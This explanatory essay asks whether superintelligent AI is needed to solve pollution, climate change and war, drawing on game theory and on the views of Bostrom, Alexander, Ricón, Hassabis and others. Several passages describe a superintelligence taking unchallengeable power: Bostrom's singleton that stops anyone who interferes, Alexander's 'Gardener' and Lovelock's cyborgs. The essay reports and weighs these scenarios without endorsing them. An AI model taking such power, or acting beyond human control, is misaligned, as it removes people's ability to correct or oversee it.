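# Whether humanity needs superintelligent AI to solve pollution, climate change and war

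## What a global coordination problem is, and what "needed" means

A superintelligent AI would be far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science, planning and negotiation. Nobody has built one yet. Some people hope for one because humanity has long known about pollution, climate change and war and has ended none of them. They think a greater mind might solve these problems if our own minds and institutions can't. Whether they are right depends on what sort of problems these are and on what "need" means.

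The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it could do only one thing. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they don't qualify either. They are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect, and they do worse than an individual at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. If organised science counted, humanity would already have a superintelligence.

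As of late 2026, superintelligence has not been built. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, treats it as a prospect to prepare for, but describes present AI as already speeding up scientific discovery. So there is a wide range between no AI and superintelligence, and much of the dispute is about how much people could achieve within it.

### How everyone can want something and nobody do it

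People use "global coordination problem" loosely for any problem that many countries would have to act together to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates two kinds of problem that the phrase covers. In a coordination problem in the strict sense, the parties want the same outcome but lack information. For example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's, and one phone call would fix it. The call would not help in a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all contributed but each party does better by not contributing, so the contributions may never come.

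The usual temptation is to free ride, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing. Free riding is easiest with public goods. Definitions of a public good vary, but the core is that nobody can practically keep others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves as much for everyone else. Street lighting and clean air are standard examples, and a stable climate is one on a larger scale.

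The problem gets worse as the group grows. David Hume observed in the 1730s that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Economists study the situation with simple models. In the one used in Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), each country either cooperates or defects, and its payoff depends on that choice and on how many countries cooperate. In a version with numbers, there are 100 identical countries. A country that cuts emissions loses 9.5 units, and each country's cut gives 1 unit to every country, including itself. If *z* countries cut emissions, each of them gets *z* − 9.5 and each of the others gets *z*.

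| How many of the other 99 countries cut | Payoff to a country that cuts | Payoff to a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.5 | 0 |
| 49 | 40.5 | 49 |
| 99 | 90.5 | 99 |

In every row, a country does better by 8.5 if it doesn't cut. A country that cuts creates 100 units of benefit, but it gives up 9.5 to do so and receives only 1 of them. If all countries cut, each gains 90.5, but a country that doesn't cut while the other 99 do gains 99. Each therefore prefers not to cut, whatever it expects the others to do, and all end at 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

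Every government in this example has worked out its own interest correctly, and a cleverer adviser who cared only about that government's payoff would give the same advice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) raises the same worry about AI, warning that defection may look rational to an assistant that serves only its user. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the parallel example of a superintelligence that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly but still cannot beat a competent human, because the game has no winning strategy. To get the 100 countries from 0 to 90.5, someone has to change the game they are playing.

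The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways of doing that. The first is to remove the tempting option, as a fence removes the option of grazing without limit on common land. The second is to change what the options lead to. In the example, a fine of more than 8.5 on every country that does not cut would do this, as would a technology that brought the cost of cutting below 1. The third is to change what the parties care about. Because there are 99 other countries, a country would find cutting worthwhile if it valued each one's gain at only 9 percent of its own, since 1 plus 99 times 0.09 is about 9.9, which is more than the cost of 9.5.

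Within a country, a fine is the familiar answer because the state can collect it, but no authority can collect fines from countries. A country that breaks an agreement may be taken to the International Court of Justice, but as the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, explains, nobody can make it defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses. International agreements therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member gains by keeping the agreement. In the models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

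Without such an authority, a country may refuse to join a treaty, or join and then cheat. Barrett points out that international law has a norm against cheating but none against staying out, because the freedom to stay out is part of sovereignty. The world could therefore fail to cut its emissions even if every government kept to the treaties it joined.

The example leaves out that real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure, and that they choose again every year. Repeated choice lets countries reward and punish one another, which can help. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that it can also make matters worse when the problem is greenhouse gases, which build up over time. A country that emits more today leaves more gas in the air, which pushes other countries to emit less later. A country that invests little in clean technology also gives the others more reason to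 invest. Each country therefore has a motive to pollute beyond disregard for its neighbours.

The model also leaves out thresholds, which can make cooperation easier. Suppose a catastrophe would lower every country's payoff by 50 unless at least 80 countries cut emissions. If 79 others are already cutting, the next country gets 70.5 by joining them and 29 by holding out, so self-interest now favours cutting. The situation is then closer to that of the two friends and the cathedral. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) discusses cases of this kind and cites a finding by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg that the prisoner's dilemma returns when countries do not know where the threshold lies. A lack of knowledge can therefore remove the incentive to cut. If the climate does have a sharp threshold, science good enough to locate it would give some governments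 a selfish reason to act.

### Four obstacles

Free riding is only one of the reasons why problems go unsolved. In a blog post on grand claims about AI, Peter Levine asks why our condition has not improved enormously since 1800, when the world had, by his count, about a tenth as many human brains. He answers that people who agree on a goal still struggle to act together, that thinking and acting use up physical resources, that legitimate interests conflict, as when two groups need the same land, and that some people want to dominate or hurt others. The list is useful, although Levine says he has not studied the serious scholarship on AI, and he understates the progress of two centuries in which life expectancy more than doubled.

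For the problems at issue here it helps to sort the obstacles into four.

- **Knowledge.** People do not know what to do.
- **Means.** They know what would work and cannot afford it, or the technology does not exist.
- **Incentive.** They know what would work and can afford it, but each gains by leaving it to others, and nobody can enforce a bargain. The 100 countries have this problem and no other.
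- **Aims.** They want different things. In a distributive conflict, a dispute over who wins and who loses from a policy, there may be no outcome that everyone prefers to the present one.

More intelligence would help with some of these problems much more than others. It is most directly useful when knowledge is missing, and it can supply missing means through research. It helps with an incentive problem only if it changes the payoffs or provides enforcement. When aims conflict, even a perfect problem-solver must first settle whose aims to serve, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would settle that.

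The mix of obstacles differs between pollution, climate change and war. Much pollution stays within one country, where the government can force polluters to cut it, so the main obstacles are the cost and disagreement over who bears it. Incentives between countries matter more when the damage crosses borders, but they can still favour action. According to Barrett, banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban at home even if no other country acted.

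Among nations, climate change is close to a pure case of the incentive obstacle, with the added cost of clean energy. Between generations, it is a conflict of aims. Older, richer people today pass most of the damage on to people who are young, poor or not yet born, and would not themselves be better off for cutting back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that among individuals climate change is not even a collective action problem but "worse than that."

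War begins with conflicting aims, for instance over territory. But fighting destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to war. The leading explanations for why they fail to reach it are that each side hides its true strength and that neither can guarantee that it will keep its promises.

### Four claims and two meanings of "needed"

People who discuss AI and global problems often conflate four claims. The first is that superintelligence is *necessary*, meaning that the problem will stay unsolved without it. The second is that it is *sufficient*, meaning that the problem will be solved once we have it. The third, which is much weaker, is that it *would help*. The fourth is that it would come *in time*, before the damage is done or the war has started.

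None of the first three claims implies that superintelligence is necessary. A helicopter is sufficient for getting to the top of most hills, but people can also walk up. Bostrom writes that it is hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not "either solve or at least help us solve", and names disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He is claiming that superintelligence would be sufficient or at least helpful, which leaves open whether we could solve these problems without it.

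For superintelligence to be sufficient, governments must also act on its advice, or it must have the power to act without them. It might draft an excellent climate treaty that 100 governments decline to sign. Bostrom thinks it quite likely that it would have this power, since the first superintelligence might be able to bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who tried to interfere. He may be right, but wanting a wise adviser is very different from wanting an unstoppable ruler, and a person who wants superintelligence to "solve" these problems could mean either.

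Even if the other claims hold, superintelligence could arrive too late to help. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime, and a superintelligence built after a nuclear war would not have prevented it. The order of events is central to Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence soon. He argues that superintelligence may protect us from the misuse of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism if we build it before that technology exists, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers in turn. The same reasoning is also a reason not to rely on superintelligence for urgent problems unless we are confident about when it will arrive.

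"Needed" can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, it means that solving the problem is impossible without superintelligent AI. One clear case of people solving a problem by themselves is enough to refute that claim for problems of the same kind. In the weak sense, it means that success without such AI is too unlikely. A past success is much weaker evidence against this claim, because the next problem may be harder. Estimating the odds also requires a deadline and some agreement on what counts as success (ending all war is a very different target from preventing war between nuclear powers).

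Claims that we need superintelligence also require a comparison with the alternative, and superintelligence brings its own dangers. Bostrom's list includes creators who build it to serve only themselves and well-meaning programmers who give it the wrong goal by mistake. In an invented example, someone might put humanity's chance of stopping dangerous warming at 30 percent without superintelligence and 60 percent with it, but still oppose building it because they see a 20 percent chance that doing so ends in catastrophe. Another person could accept the same figures and conclude that we need it.

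There are three positions on this question. The first is that humanity is too badly organised to solve its global problems, and only an intelligence greater than ours can. The second is that we already know the remedies but lack the incentive or the political will to apply them. Political will here means the readiness of those with power to adopt and enforce policies that disadvantage them or their supporters. The third is that better tools, well short of superintelligence, would be enough.

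## The case that humanity needs superintelligence

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was a mathematician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His "ultra-intelligent machine" is roughly what we now call superintelligence. Such a machine would also be better than us at designing machines, so it could design still better ones.

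Good's sentence combines two claims, that superintelligence is necessary and that it has to come soon. His abstract is mostly about how brains store meaning and memory, and it doesn't name the danger that would otherwise finish us. (Good later came to fear that the machine itself would be the danger.) Other writers have since supplied most of the missing argument, though none of them makes all of it. Put together, it goes like this:

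1. Our global problems are growing faster than our capacity to govern them.
2. Ordinary means, such as diplomacy, education and better institutions, cannot raise that capacity enough in time.
3. Superintelligence could raise it, or could govern in our place.
4. Therefore, humanity needs superintelligence.

The conclusion that humanity needs superintelligence follows only if "ordinary means" covers everything short of it. This matters because most of the people who make the best case that we are falling behind recommend other solutions.

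### Problems that outgrow our ability to manage them

In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon defines ingenuity as ideas that people can use to solve practical problems. He argues that growing populations, tighter connections between distant places and faster change all raise the amount a society needs, and that the supply doesn't always keep up. He distinguishes technical ingenuity, such as a new crop, from social ingenuity, such as a law or a well-run market. He worries more about the social kind, because a society without decent institutions won't produce many technical ideas or use them well.

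The gap can also widen by itself. When water or farmland runs short, a society needs better institutions to share it out. But scarcity also gives powerful groups more reason to grab what is left and block reforms that would take it from them.

If humanity is short of ideas, a superintelligence that could produce many of them seems an obvious remedy. Homer-Dixon did not propose this, and his account gives a reason for doubt, because a landowner who blocks a good water law will block it even if a superintelligence drafted it.

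Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more exact version of the premise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful), and we cannot put any back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we first leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition."

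He means the way the world is run now. States cannot reliably stop a determined individual from doing something that nearly everyone wants to forbid. They also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other, especially where their security is at stake. Many people act in their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

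Bostrom supports the idea with alternative histories. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In one of his histories, it requires only glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, hundreds would be willing to destroy a city, and no government could find them all.

War and climate change could also have been far more dangerous without people being any more foolish or wicked. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles on submarines, so neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had a strong reason to strike first. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, we might have faced 15 or 20°C of warming by the end of the century instead of about 3°C.

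These examples show that bad luck alone could make a problem too hard for our institutions to solve, but not that this has already happened. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Anyone who thinks that pollution and warming are already too hard for us to solve also needs to explain why we can't improve fast enough.

### Why we might not improve in time

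Human nature may be one reason these problems persist. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that our moral instincts evolved in small groups with simple tools, when people could harm only those nearby. We care most about the near future and people we know. We feel little responsibility for harm we cause together with millions of others, and our sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. These instincts worked well enough in small communities, but they make it hard for democracies to cut emissions, because voters have to make sacrifices for strangers, many of whom are not yet born.

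Persson and Savulescu think moral education works too slowly to close the gap. They propose moral enhancement and want research into drugs and other biomedical means of making people more altruistic and just. In a 2008 paper they warned that making people more intelligent would speed up the science that puts the means of mass destruction within reach, without making anyone less inclined to use them. This is nearly the opposite of Good's view, although he also started from the view that we are in danger as we are.

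Bostrom doubts that better motives would be enough. He imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a fraction of their income, but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half of us. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent, that would protect us only from actions that save between 1 and 2 percent of income. Any that saved more would still ruin us.

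Reducing the number of people who would destroy civilisation on purpose would also help little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because we have little idea how many such people it would take to destroy civilisation. If the number needed could lie anywhere within a range of four powers of ten, halving the number of such people covers about 0.3 of one power, or 7.5 percent of the range. All these figures are guesses. Bostrom also makes an exception for a radical re-engineering of human nature across the whole world, and Persson and Savulescu could reply that they propose to investigate something similar.

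Bostrom has better evidence about how slowly governments act. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start by accident, and at the peak there were 70,000 warheads. Getting rid of most of them would have reduced the danger and, by his estimate, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Treaties take time to explain, negotiate and set up, and an early supporter may change its mind before the last reluctant country is ready to join, but with some technologies we might have only days to act.

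James Lovelock, the scientist who developed the Gaia theory of the Earth as a self-regulating system, attributed the failure to deal with climate change to limited human intelligence. "I don't think we're yet evolved to the point where we're clever enough," he told the Guardian a few months after the Copenhagen climate summit failed, in an interview that Common Dreams (2010) reprinted. He also suggested that it might be necessary "to put democracy on hold for a while". In response, *Too Stupid* (2010), in the London Review of Books, remarked that Lovelock had always been more attuned to the planet than to the people living on it.

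James Lovelock's two remarks don't fit together very well. If suspending democracy would let a government cut emissions, somebody already knows what to do, and stupidity isn't the main obstacle. One failed summit is also weak evidence about the limits of human intelligence. In the summary of the interview on his website's *In the media* page, Lovelock blames inertia and democracy. The page also lists a 2012 report in which he admitted to having been "alarmist" about climate change.

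The blogger Scott Alexander makes a better argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), because it holds even if everyone is clever. Moloch is a child-eating god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander uses the name for any competition that pushes people into giving up things they all value. In one of his examples, which José Luis Ricón retells in a reply on his blog, Nintil, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700.

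But a farm that switches off its filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch off theirs, and soon every farm is earning nothing again. The example of the 100 countries has the same structure. Alexander finds similar traps in arms races, in low-paid factory work and in countries that cut taxes to attract business. A government can fine polluters within its own country, but politicians compete for votes and donations, and governments compete with one another, so they fall into similar traps.

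Alexander also expects things to get worse. He thinks four things have so far kept these competitions from ruining us: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and deliberate coordination. Technology can weaken the first three. Even a cruel employer must let human workers sleep, for example, but an employer with robots can run them without sleep and doesn't need to attract workers at all. We would then depend almost entirely on deliberate coordination, and Alexander doubts that it would be enough.

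### Three ways superintelligence might succeed

People who hope for superintelligence imagine different roles for it. It might invent technology that makes cooperation unnecessary, help governments reach better agreements, or impose a solution.

Technology leaders mostly hope AI will help through new inventions. "I think we need the cavalry today," Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told TIME in April 2025 (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). On the climate, he said, "I don't think we're going to get collective action together quick enough," and he saw no solution except more technology, including technology developed with AI's help. He hopes for fusion power, much better batteries and new superconductors, which together could make clean energy cost almost nothing. Cheap energy would make desalinating seawater affordable,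 and an end to scarcity would remove a major source of conflict.

If clean energy were that cheap, the 100 countries would all cut their emissions out of self-interest, however bad they were at cooperating. This is why people who despair of politics are drawn to technological solutions.

Hassabis, though, was talking about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Superintelligence would go well beyond that. He thinks new technology is necessary and that AI would help to produce it, but he accepts that some problems would remain. When Perrigo asked who would own all the new wealth, Hassabis replied that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. He also said that whether countries and companies will cooperate on AI keeps him up at night, so he too is counting on some collective action.

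Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was more pessimistic about politics. At a summit on AI and energy in Washington in October 2024, he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it," and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." He was discussing the electricity that AI consumes, so this was partly an argument for letting the industry use more of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more optimistic, though he did not say that only superintelligence could fix the climate. In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, he listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace, and wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away.

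All three men stand to gain if people believe them. Google owns the company that Hassabis runs, Altman's company sells AI, and Schmidt invests in it. That doesn't make them wrong, and Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, knows better than most people what AI can do for science. But none of the three has special expertise in how fast governments can act together, and they offer no evidence for their opinions about it.

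A superintelligence could also broker agreements between governments. It might find a bargain that no diplomat had thought of, or check whether each side was keeping its word. This would help most where governments want a deal but don't trust each other. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that surveillance would make matters worse, since strong states have fought the bloodiest wars. A broker would help least in a case like that of the 100 countries, which already know which deal is best.

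The remaining problem is enforcement. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. Bostrom argues that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, whatever its other faults. He thinks some of these problems "may be unsolvable" while there are many independent powers at the top. His examples include arms races, a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and one state or group using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else.

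Alexander's solution is a singleton with good values. He writes that the only way to stop competition from eroding everything we care about is "to install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values." A king could not do this because he would have to compete with other kings, but a superintelligence might, since a machine that can improve its own design could become too powerful for anyone to challenge. Alexander knows that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be the worst trap of all, but he thinks we should try anyway because he expects competition to destroy us otherwise.

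But a singleton doesn't have to be a machine. Bostrom also mentions a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and even a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another. When he wrote about the vulnerable world fourteen years later, he considered much stronger global governance and much more effective policing as remedies. In an extreme version of the policing, everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond. He estimated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

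Bostrom did not say that we should build such a system, and the objections to it are easy to see. It would run on fairly ordinary AI. The hard part would be creating a world authority that governments would obey, and superintelligence would help mainly by being too powerful for governments to refuse.

Lovelock later predicted, in *Novacene* (2019), that electronic beings much cleverer than us, which he called cyborgs, would soon share the planet and look after the climate for their own sake. An extract in Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, explains that they would need living things to keep the Earth cool, and he told Science Focus in *James Lovelock* that they would be "obliged to join us" in the work. On this view, nobody has to persuade a government or teach a machine to be good. Springer Nature Communities' *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*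 notes that he found the future of AI less grim than Bostrom did.

The weakness of the idea is that it may hold only for a time. Lovelock himself qualified it with the words "initially at least", and *Gaia as Cyborg* (2019) includes a similar qualification in its summary of the book. If the cyborgs ever found another way to keep cool, they would no longer have this reason to keep us around. Even before then, a climate that suits machines might not suit people.

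### Who actually claims that we need it

Sorting these writers by what they say about superintelligence gives a rather short list of people who think we can't do without it.

| Writer | Preferred remedy | Claim about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultra-intelligent machine, soon | Human survival depends on it |
| Alexander | A Gardener with human values | A Gardener is the only way, and superintelligence could be one |
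| Bostrom | A good singleton, for some problems | It is one possible kind of singleton |
| Hassabis | New technology, developed with AI | He claims only that advanced AI would help |
| Schmidt | AI, without tight limits on its growth | AI is a better bet than hoping we get organised |
| Altman | More capable AI | It will help to fix the climate in time |
| Lovelock | In 2010, perhaps a pause in democracy | In 2019, a prediction that it will keep the Earth cool |
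| Homer-Dixon | More ingenuity, especially social | None |
| Persson and Savulescu | Moral enhancement | None |

Good says outright that humanity needs superintelligence but barely argues for it. Alexander argues at length, but his argument is for a Gardener. To conclude that we need a superintelligence, he must also assume that no human institution could ever fill that role. His essay is therefore the best place to test whether our failures so far show that we cannot succeed.

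### Does past failure show that we cannot succeed?

Ricón replied on Nintil at the end of 2015 that Alexander had mixed traps we are stuck in with traps we have already left. For most of history, for example, any gain in food production led to more people rather than richer people, so most stayed close to subsistence. The Industrial Revolution ended that in the countries it reached, as an unplanned side effect of rapid invention. Arms races are real too, but the world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk since the Cold War, and some countries live happily without an army. Ricón also cites research that found no general race to the bottom in pollution standards, and an experiment in which actual prisoners played the prisoner's dilemma and often cooperated.

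Ricón thinks Alexander is wrong to treat people as completely selfish. He suggests that if we are only 95 percent selfish, we can escape many of the traps, because people who care a little about others will build institutions that change everyone's incentives. A little concern for others was enough in the example of the 100 countries, but Bostrom's example of the tempting 1 percent shows that it can be too little when the harm is spread thinly over billions of people.

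Ricón proposes a contract for the lake in which every farmer promises to run a filter. It binds only if all thousand sign, and a court then fines anyone who breaks it. A farmer who refuses to sign leaves everyone earning nothing, himself included, so it seems he should sign. The contract solves the problem of cheating, and a lawyer could write it without the help of a superintelligence.

Even in the lake example, refusal is harder to deal with than it looks. If one farmer holds out, the other 999 can replace the contract with one that excludes him. They would then earn $699 each instead of nothing, while he would earn $999. A farmer who expects this has a good reason to refuse. Ricón discusses a farmer who demands payment for signing. He points out that paying him would change who gets the money but not the total of $700,000, and he leaves such disputes to the courts.

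Countries have no such court. If 99 of the 100 countries were ready to cut their emissions and one refused, the 99 would still get 89.5 units each by going ahead, and the one that refused would get 99, so their threat to call off the agreement would not be very believable. Ricón's contract therefore doesn't work for the climate, and he doesn't really claim it does. He relied on solar power, more efficient turbines and, with luck, fusion to deal with global warming. Hassabis has much the same hope, except that Ricón expected people to manage the inventing.

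Judging humanity by its unsolved problems is also misleading. We stop listing problems once we solve them, so the list will make us look incompetent however many we have solved. Ricón similarly predicts that today's "Molochs", or coordination failures, will end up in history books. Bostrom would answer that a good record doesn't protect us from the next dangerous invention, and that we may have come this far by luck. But if our record is a poor guide to problems we haven't met yet, our past failures don't show that those problems are beyond us.

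Ricón concludes that "there is no need for an AI mastermind." He says that we can cooperate but doesn't claim that we necessarily will, and he allows that the world may need global governance if terrorists get biological or nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks we could solve these problems but probably won't can therefore accept nearly everything he says and still want superintelligence.

Ricón replies that Alexander's plan requires us to build a superintelligence and then make it nice, both of which are hard. He would rather rely on many overlapping institutions and a little altruism, which "seems a bit easier." Neither he nor Alexander estimates the odds that either plan would work.

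## The case that the obstacle is political will and incentives

Ricón thinks people can cooperate without an AI mastermind. Alex Friedman's *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026) imagines what such a mastermind would tell them. In 2035, after $15 trillion of investment, someone has built a mind, called the Oracle, that can apparently solve any problem. Its makers ask how people can live longer and more prosperous lives, and it tells them to decarbonise the world economy at once. When they ask how, the Oracle says it is only reading their own research back to them. It replies that they have had the plan since the early 2020s, and that the plan requires more than $6 trillion of investment a year.

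Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, concludes that technology companies have mistaken "a willpower problem" for an information problem. He grants that superintelligence will arrive and work, whereas many critics of the AI industry say it is a long way off. Advances in AI therefore cannot refute him on that point.

But Friedman wrote the Oracle's lines, and a real superintelligence might know something we don't, such as a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. He mentions fusion and room-temperature superconductors, but thinks they would come too late, because warming would already be reinforcing itself. His case against waiting for new knowledge therefore depends partly on timing.

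### What we already know how to do

In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026), Samuel Dotson, who models energy systems for the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the same diagnosis in nonfiction. He writes that scientists have understood the causes of climate change and its solutions for decades, that solar panels and wind turbines have become cheap, and that there are plenty of technical reports. He blames the delay in acting on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will.

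James Temple (2024) responded in MIT Technology Review to Altman's promise that AI would help to fix the climate by pointing to electricity. Existing nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries are technologies that could together clean up the power sector, but when he wrote, the United States still got 60 percent of its electricity from fossil fuels. Temple calls this a failure of regulation as much as of technology. The world has spent trillions of dollars on power plants, steel mills, boilers and cars that burn fossil fuels, and few owners will scrap them while they still work. Any stricter law or large new wind farm will also cost some people money or spoil their view.

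Temple is more careful than Dotson about how much we know. He points out that nobody has yet found clean and competitive ways to fertilise crops or fly planes. The claim that we already have the technology is therefore true of electricity but only partly true of everything else. Electricity still counts against the view that we are waiting for an invention.

### Who stands in the way

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main fight over climate policy is a distributive conflict between winners and losers inside each country. A coal company, for example, would fight a climate law even if every other government had already passed one. Aklin and Mildenberger reject the usual explanation for why governments don't apply remedies they know about, which is that countries free ride on each other's efforts.

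Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions of the free-riding theory, as Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarise the argument in *Comment*. The first is that countries should reciprocate, cutting emissions when others do and holding back when others hold back. The second is that they should do nothing unless a treaty limits free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger looked for these patterns in statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for them weak. Governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries were doing, and whether or not there was a treaty to stop free riding.

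In 2001 the United States, then the largest emitter, announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. The European Union still ratified it the next year and opened a carbon market in 2005, although on the free-riding theory the other countries should have lost interest. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports full legal compliance with the treaty's emission commitments. Canada did withdraw in 2011, and its environment minister complained that the treaty didn't cover the United States or China, so other countries' behaviour mattered to at least one government. Australia's carbon price depended on domestic politics. A Labor government introduced it in 2012, and its opponents repealed it in 2014 after winning the next election.

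This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. In the example of the 100 countries, a country's best choice never depends on what the others do, so the simplest free-riding model predicts no reciprocity. The model can also explain some action without a treaty. If one large country got 10 units of benefit from its own cut instead of 1, it would make the cut on its own, because the cost is only 9.5. Free-riding theory predicts that countries will do too little, and they do. Aklin and Mildenberger say that their theory and the free-riding theory often predict the same behaviour.

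A later set of experiments partly supports each side. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested in ten major emitting countries whether one government's pledge raises support for ambitious policy abroad. They found that only unconditional pledges did. Offers to cut emissions if others do, which are standard in bargaining over a shared problem, don't seem to win over foreign publics. But if climate politics were purely domestic, a foreign pledge shouldn't have made any difference.

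Levine, in *what if climate change isn't a tragedy of the commons?*, calls the implications of the 2020 paper "profound", and they are for the question of whether we need superintelligence. If free riding is the obstacle, someone has to enforce a bargain among countries, which is the job Scott Alexander wants his Gardener to do. If the obstacle is opposition from people at home who would lose from a policy, a country can act without a world authority as soon as the policy's supporters outvote its opponents or buy them off. Both obstacles could be real, however, since even a country with no coal mines gets only a small share of the benefit from its own emissions cuts.

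Stoddard and colleagues examine why annual carbon dioxide emissions were about 60 percent higher after three decades of climate diplomacy than in 1990. Fossil fuels and industry released more carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion). The researchers consider nine kinds of explanation, from the design of treaties to people's lifestyles, and find that the exercise of power plays a part in all of them. Fossil fuel companies, for example, lobbied against climate policies while claiming to support the 2015 Paris Agreement. According to the researchers, the industry's lobbying is also why the agreement never explicitly mentions using less fossil fuel. They think badly designed treaties did some harm, but much less than deliberate obstruction and the failure of rich countries to lead.

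Stoddard and Anderson chose the nine topics and gave priority to co-authors who were good at criticising mainstream views, so it isn't very surprising that the group blamed the powerful. Listing the obstructions also doesn't show how much lower emissions would have been without them. But the lobbying is well documented, and more intelligence wouldn't obviously have stopped it, because the lobbyists understood their interests.

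REDD-Monitor's *AI climate hopium is going to burn the planet* argues that oil and gas companies are more likely to use AI to find new deposits than to find methane leaks, unless governments reward or compel them to do otherwise. Levine argues more generally that corporations and states will build AI for their own conflicting purposes.

### What thinking cannot do

Even if everyone wanted the problem solved, a superintelligence might not be able to think its way to a solution. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued this in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he says confuses intelligence with work. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells take months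 or years, whoever designs them. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He does expect such an AI to speed up science, but only as fast as the physical world allows.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often have all the pieces of an invention long before anyone puts them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. A better thinker might also learn as much from ten well-chosen experiments as we would from a thousand, and could run many at once. *Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, which produced jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years.

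That example supports the other side at least as much. The reply attributes the burst of invention to military spending, more scientists, harder work and putting brilliant people together. Scientists were no cleverer in 1945 than in 1939, but governments wanted results and paid for them, which is more or less what Friedman is asking for.

Construction, rather than experiment, is often the slow part of tackling pollution and climate change. Levine imagines a clever little robot that clears up rubbish day and night. A person with a bulldozer can move more, and both need somewhere to put the rubbish.

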